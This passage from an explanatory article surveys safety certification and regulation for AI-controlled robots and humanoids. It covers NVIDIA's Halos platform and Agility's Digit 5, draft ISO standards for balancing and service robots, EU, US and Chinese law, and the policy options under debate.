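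According to the testing company Nemko, the report doesn't quantitatively map AI to safety integrity levels (SILs), the grades that certifiers use. A developer therefore can't look up which level a Class II detector would reach.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1, which covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. Engineers are to use it with existing safety standards. Part 3 will give examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so it still needed approval before publication.

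### NVIDIA Halos and Digit 5

NVIDIA sells Halos for Robotics, a package meant to make such systems easier to certify. It includes a computer, IGX Thor, with a physically separate section for safety functions, and an operating system, Halos Core. NVIDIA also offers software that watches a workplace through fixed cameras. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, for example because the lights have dimmed. If it finds a problem, the robot falls back on its onboard safety functions.

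NVIDIA's example is a self-driving forklift that keeps stopping inside a lorry trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed. If the cameras miss someone, that person is in more danger than if the cameras only added protection. The monitor may not catch the error, because a worker crouching behind a pallet in good light may not look unusual enough to trigger it.

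Agility Robotics uses NVIDIA's IGX Thor and Halos Core for person detection in Digit 5. The components and the robot are at different stages of safety certification, though reports about the two companies' work can make it sound as if the robot is already certified.

| Item | Status according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Safety section of IGX Thor | Suitable for functions up to SIL 3, roughly equal to PL e |
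| Halos Core | Certified to automotive safety standards |
| Forklift safety concept | Inspected by the testing company TÜV Rheinland |
| Digit's safety software, AI and cybersecurity | In the inspection process at NVIDIA's own lab |
| Complete robot | Final certification by an outside company comes after the inspection |

NVIDIA's lab checks whether a customer has integrated the Halos components correctly and issues an inspection certificate. The customer then takes the certificate to a certification company, which assesses the complete system. Quartz reports that TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions accept the lab's work as part of their own processes. This should save a lot of repeated work, but it also means that NVIDIA inspects how well customers use products it sells them. An American accreditation body has approved the lab, and the president of that body's parent organisation says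 in an NVIDIA press release that the approval confirms the lab's competence and impartiality.

Neither NVIDIA nor Agility Robotics appears to have announced a certificate for the complete Digit 5. Agility describes its aim as "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. NVIDIA's Amit Goel is more ambitious, and Quartz quotes him as saying that stopping near obstacles "is not enough for a humanoid robot". To hand someone a tool, for example, a robot has to come within their reach.

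Keeping a distance still depends on detecting people. Agility says developers should measure their AI models' performance, identify the causes of failures, and keep monitoring the models after deployment. Its account gives no figure for how often Digit 5's detector misses someone. A certifier will need that figure, because even a certified computer and operating system won't stop the robot if the network classifies a crouching worker as a box.

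## Standards and laws that now apply to humanoids and other learned robots

ISO has not yet published a standard for certifying robots that have to keep their balance, such as Digit 5. General laws on machines, workplaces and consumer products already apply to these robots, but which ones matter depends on where the robot works. The table shows the main rules that would apply in early December 2026 if a maker sold the same 66 kg humanoid, with a learned controller, to a car-parts factory, a supermarket and a family.

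| Place | European Union | United States | China | What none of them settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Machinery law and workplace law | Workplace law, with voluntary industry standards | Work safety and product quality laws, with a national version of ISO 10218 | How often the robot may fall when it has to stop |
| Shop | Machinery law; workplace law protects the staff | Workplace law for staff, state injury law for customers | Product quality law | How close untrained customers may come to a robot that could fall on them |
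| Home | Machinery law, or possibly the law on household appliances | Consumer product law, with a voluntary standard | Product quality law, with a national version of ISO 13482 | Who reassesses the risks when the owner gives the robot a new chore |

Most of these laws leave the engineering detail to standards, and for a humanoid much of that detail is still missing.

### A draft standard for robots that balance

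BSI, the British standards body, describes gaps in three older standards in its proposal for a new one, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, on service robots, doesn't cover factories.

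The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels in this category. The standard would not cover a humanoid upper body on a wide, stable wheeled base.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It might therefore cover a humanoid that restocks a supermarket at night, but not one that does so while the store is open. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. The robot that kicked a girl in Xiangyang was in a public museum, and a staff member was reportedly steering it, so the draft would probably have excluded it on both grounds. The draft also excludes some loads, including molten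 metal and acid.

ISO listed the text as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced a later stage. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Novanta takes part in the drafting.

ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into a workplace. The 1984 death of the operator whom a robot pinned against a post shows why integration matters. Part 1 can set requirements for how a humanoid stops or falls, but the maker doesn't know whether the customer will run it beside a forklift lane or a rack of glass. Until Part 2 exists, each integrator will have to work out how to handle such hazards from general principles.

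According to Novanta, the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. This suits a technology that is changing quickly, but it can leave a testing company with little to measure. For example, a rule that a robot must not endanger people when it stops allows the robot to stand, sit or curl up. A limit of one fall in 42,000 stops is testable, but it makes little sense for a robot that sits down at every stop.

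### Service robots in shops and homes

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that work among the public. The current edition dates from 2014. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in it and called for a new standard for robots in public spaces.

National bodies voted on a revised draft of ISO 13482 in late 2024. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the final draft as awaiting approval. Intertek already calls the revision "EN ISO 13482:2026" on its webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but that doesn't show that ISO has published it.

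ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots, but not toys, medical devices or anything faster than 20 km/h. If a robot has several intended uses, the standard applies as long as one of them is in scope, so a company that sells the same humanoid model to factories and shops can't avoid it by calling the robot industrial. ISO is also developing requirements common to industrial and service robots, in a text it describes as a working draft.

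Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The article's introduction says the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods. That claim seems too broad, because ISO lists sections in the draft on verification for most hazards, including collisions and autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. Another annex gives an example of a test for braking distance.

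Lee's own claim, which is narrower and more convincing, is that the standard has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise as robots and people respond to each other. A robot changes what people do, which changes what the robot senses and does next. If a robot always stops for a child, for instance, the child may learn to jump in front of it for fun, and a braking test with a dummy won't reveal this.

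Lee also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, and notes that older adults are not systematically included in the groups that write the standard. The 2024 draft relies on ISO 13855, which assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. A footnote tells designers to consider whether such figures suit elderly people and children, but leaves them to find better ones. A toddler running at two metres per second would cover 25 per cent more ground than assumed before the robot stopped.

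An ISO committee could require tests with toddler-sized dummies and with people who use walking frames, even if Lee arguably asks too much of a standard. Courts and regulators, rather than ISO committees, enforce rules, and nobody can test a robot with every kind of person in every kind of home.

### The European Union

The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive applies to most robots until 19 January 2027, and the new Machinery Regulation replaces it the next day. Both require machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use, and emergency stops to end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A humanoid that collapses when someone presses the emergency stop would have difficulty meeting both requirements. ISO 13850 is stricter than the law here because it requires an emergency stop to end with the power off.

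A maker that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed, can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* (2026), from the Serbian standards body ISS, links the European version of ISO 25785-1 to the new regulation but doesn't mark it as harmonised. The project to adopt it in Europe began only in January 2026, according to DIN's document of the same title. For perhaps 18 months after the regulation takes effect, makers of balancing robots will have to show that their machines meet the legal requirements without a harmonised standard to follow.

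The regulation requires an independent body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the maker has followed every relevant standard. The same applies to such a system built into a robot, but the body assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". If a humanoid's maker trains a network to detect people and freezes it before selling the robot, the network no longer evolves, so on a strict reading the maker could assess it without an independent assessor. On a broader reading, the term covers any behaviour that came from training. The broader reading would protect people better, because a frozen detector can miss a crouching worker just as easily as one that keeps learning. But independent assessors would have few detailed criteria to apply until specifications such as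 ISO/IEC TS 22440 are ready.

The regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy never act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is easy to apply to a robot arm in a foundry, but the maker of a household humanoid could define the task as "housework" and the space as "the home", which would rule out almost nothing.

This regulation may not apply to robots in the home. It leaves certain household appliances to the EU's laws on electrical and radio equipment, and a maker could argue that a robot that does the dishes is such an appliance. A regulator might well disagree, because a 66 kg machine that can fall on a child has little in common with a small kitchen appliance.

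### The AI Act and its changed timetable

The EU's AI Act originally imposed further duties on makers of AI safety components that needed independent assessment. Makers would have had to manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the AI was accurate and robust. For machinery, these duties were due to start in August 2027.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has changed this. Parliament approved it in June 2026, and the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as help for companies that leaves the main provisions intact. The Council gave its final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament's research service expects the amended Act to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's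 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

The AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which is the important change for robots. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, makers may use the AI Act's standards, but the paper points out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

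They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has any record to show what went wrong. The Machinery Regulation partly covers this by requiring machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety software's decisions, and makers to keep the data for a year. But the data are for national authorities that request them, so the driver might never see them. And if the forklift's network is frozen, the maker could argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

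Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. For machinery, at least, "cosmetic" seems too strong, since a robot maker now faces one main law instead of two. But the maker still doesn't know what the Commission will add to that law by 2028, which makes it difficult to design a robot for sale in 2029.

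People injured by a robot can also sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The threat of damages may make manufacturers more careful sooner than any standard does, although damages compensate people only after they are hurt.

### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. In factories, the main duty falls on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has no standard specific to robots and applies its general rules on guarding machines and switching them off for maintenance.

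The rule on switching off machines requires workers to cut the power and then release or block any stored energy before servicing. A standing humanoid stores about 520 joules from its height alone, so its owner has to sit it down or hang it from a frame first. A robot that has frozen mid-step may need help with either.

The trade association A3 publishes the main voluntary standards. R15.06 is the American version of ISO 10218, and R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. Prather and Keller's group concludes that a humanoid that moves like a person would generally count as a "Type C" mobile manipulator under R15.08. A factory can use that classification as a starting point, but the group notes that it is based only on a robot's physical structure, not on what the robot can do.

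These standards are voluntary, but OSHA can cite them, along with a manufacturer's warnings, as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. A factory that ignores a manufacturer's instruction to keep people away from a humanoid would find it hard to claim that nobody knew the robot was dangerous.

In the supermarket, workplace law protects only the cashier, although the customer has had no training and the cashier may have had some. If the robot fell on both of them, OSHA could investigate the cashier's injury, but the customer would mostly have to rely on suing under state law.

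No regulator approves the robot before a family buys it. Federal law requires makers to report dangerous defects promptly and allows regulators to seek recalls. A maker can have the robot tested against UL 3300, which Intertek lists among the North American requirements for service robots. No federal safety law specifically for humanoids appears to be in force.

### China

China is writing rules for humanoids faster than anyone else. In August 2026, the industry ministry proposed setting at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft plan covers testing, safety, ethics and a system of unique identifiers for robots. The ministry says China has developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total.

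China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, object handling and simulated testing. The code GB/T marks a national standard as recommended, not mandatory, and Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) confirms this for the part on perception.

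Unlike the ISO drafters, the Chinese committees have chosen many specific figures. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of them:

- On level ground without a load, the robot can walk stably at one metre per second or more.
- It senses the state of its own body at least 200 times a second.
- It succeeds in at least 90 per cent of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and 85 per cent for soft or fragile ones.
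- Near people, it should walk no faster than 0.5 metres per second.

Only the last of these is mainly about safety. A robot can fumble one cup in ten and still meet the grasping requirement, even if the cups contain hot tea.

Beijing Daily calls the speed limit a safety "red line", but also describes it as a suggested maximum. The limit would help with stopping, since 0.5 metres per second is about the fastest the humanoid in the earlier balance example can walk and still stop without taking another step. But a collision at that speed could still exceed ISO's limit of 280 newtons on the chest. If the 66 kg robot walked squarely into an adult who was free to move, the spring model gives a force of about 395 newtons. A robot moving at this speed would have to weigh no more than about 18 kg to stay within the ISO limit.

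E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, says in the same article that the figures are minimums. E says the authorities wanted leading companies and research institutes to give the young industry early guidance without restricting its choice of technology. Gasgoo names Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi among those that worked on the perception standard. These companies know more about humanoids than most officials do, but they also have to sell them, so they may set minimums that they can already meet.

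On 2 December 2026, the ministry announced a consultation on a mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoids. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that humanoids would have to keep reminding people that they are robots, and would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which should make it easier to trace the robot after an accident.

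The ministry is also consulting on eight mandatory standards, including ones on the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. These could eventually matter more than the first six because makers would have to follow them. But the consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start these projects, so it doesn't yet include a force limit or fall test that an engineer could use.

### New laws, new tests or the existing method

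*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper, reviews policies in the US, the UK and the EU. It argues that existing rules don't fully cover the physical, informational, economic and social risks of embodied AI. It calls for mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability rules, and plans for the effects on jobs and society.

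The strongest objection to mandatory certification is that nobody yet knows what test a humanoid should pass. If a law required 3 million hours of operation without an incident, the 1,000 robots needed to collect them in four months would cost $20 million at $20,000 each, and the company might have to repeat the test after retraining the controller. Only the largest companies could afford this. A dangerous robot might pass a cheaper test, and people would then trust it too much because it was certified. Clearer liability rules avoid this problem, since a court can judge an injury without a standard test.

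Prather and Keller's IEEE study group first wants a shared classification of robots, to make clear which requirements apply to which machine. It calls stability the critical bottleneck and says it is the area that most urgently needs measures and safety tests. Without such measures, two laboratories could push the same robot in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is stable.

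Agreeing on classes and measures takes years, though, and companies are already selling humanoids. Stability is also only part of safety, since a robot that stays upright when shoved in a test can still hand a knife to a toddler. A maker might advertise a good stability score as proof of general safety.

Other engineers would rather extend ISO 10218's method of assessing each application. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes this as the North American approach and contrasts it with a Chinese framework that grades the robot's intelligence. The IEEE group partly shares this view. It calls for new standards and says that extending current requirements alone won't be enough, but its review of nine uses recommends extending ISO 10218 for warehouses and factories and building on ISO 13482 for homes. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, also starts from how and where the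 robot is used.

An advantage of this approach is that factories can already use it for a humanoid with one fixed job. It also avoids setting detailed rules for a technology that may look quite different in five years. For example, if ISO had written a detailed standard around robots that stop by standing still, Digit 5 might not have complied, because it sits down.

The cost becomes a problem when the robot has many jobs. If each assessment takes an engineer one week, a factory with one application pays for one week of work. A household robot with 200 chores would need nearly four years of work, and much of the result would apply only to that home. No family will pay for this, so the maker would have to assess the chores for an imagined typical home, and that assessment may not cover homes with toddlers.
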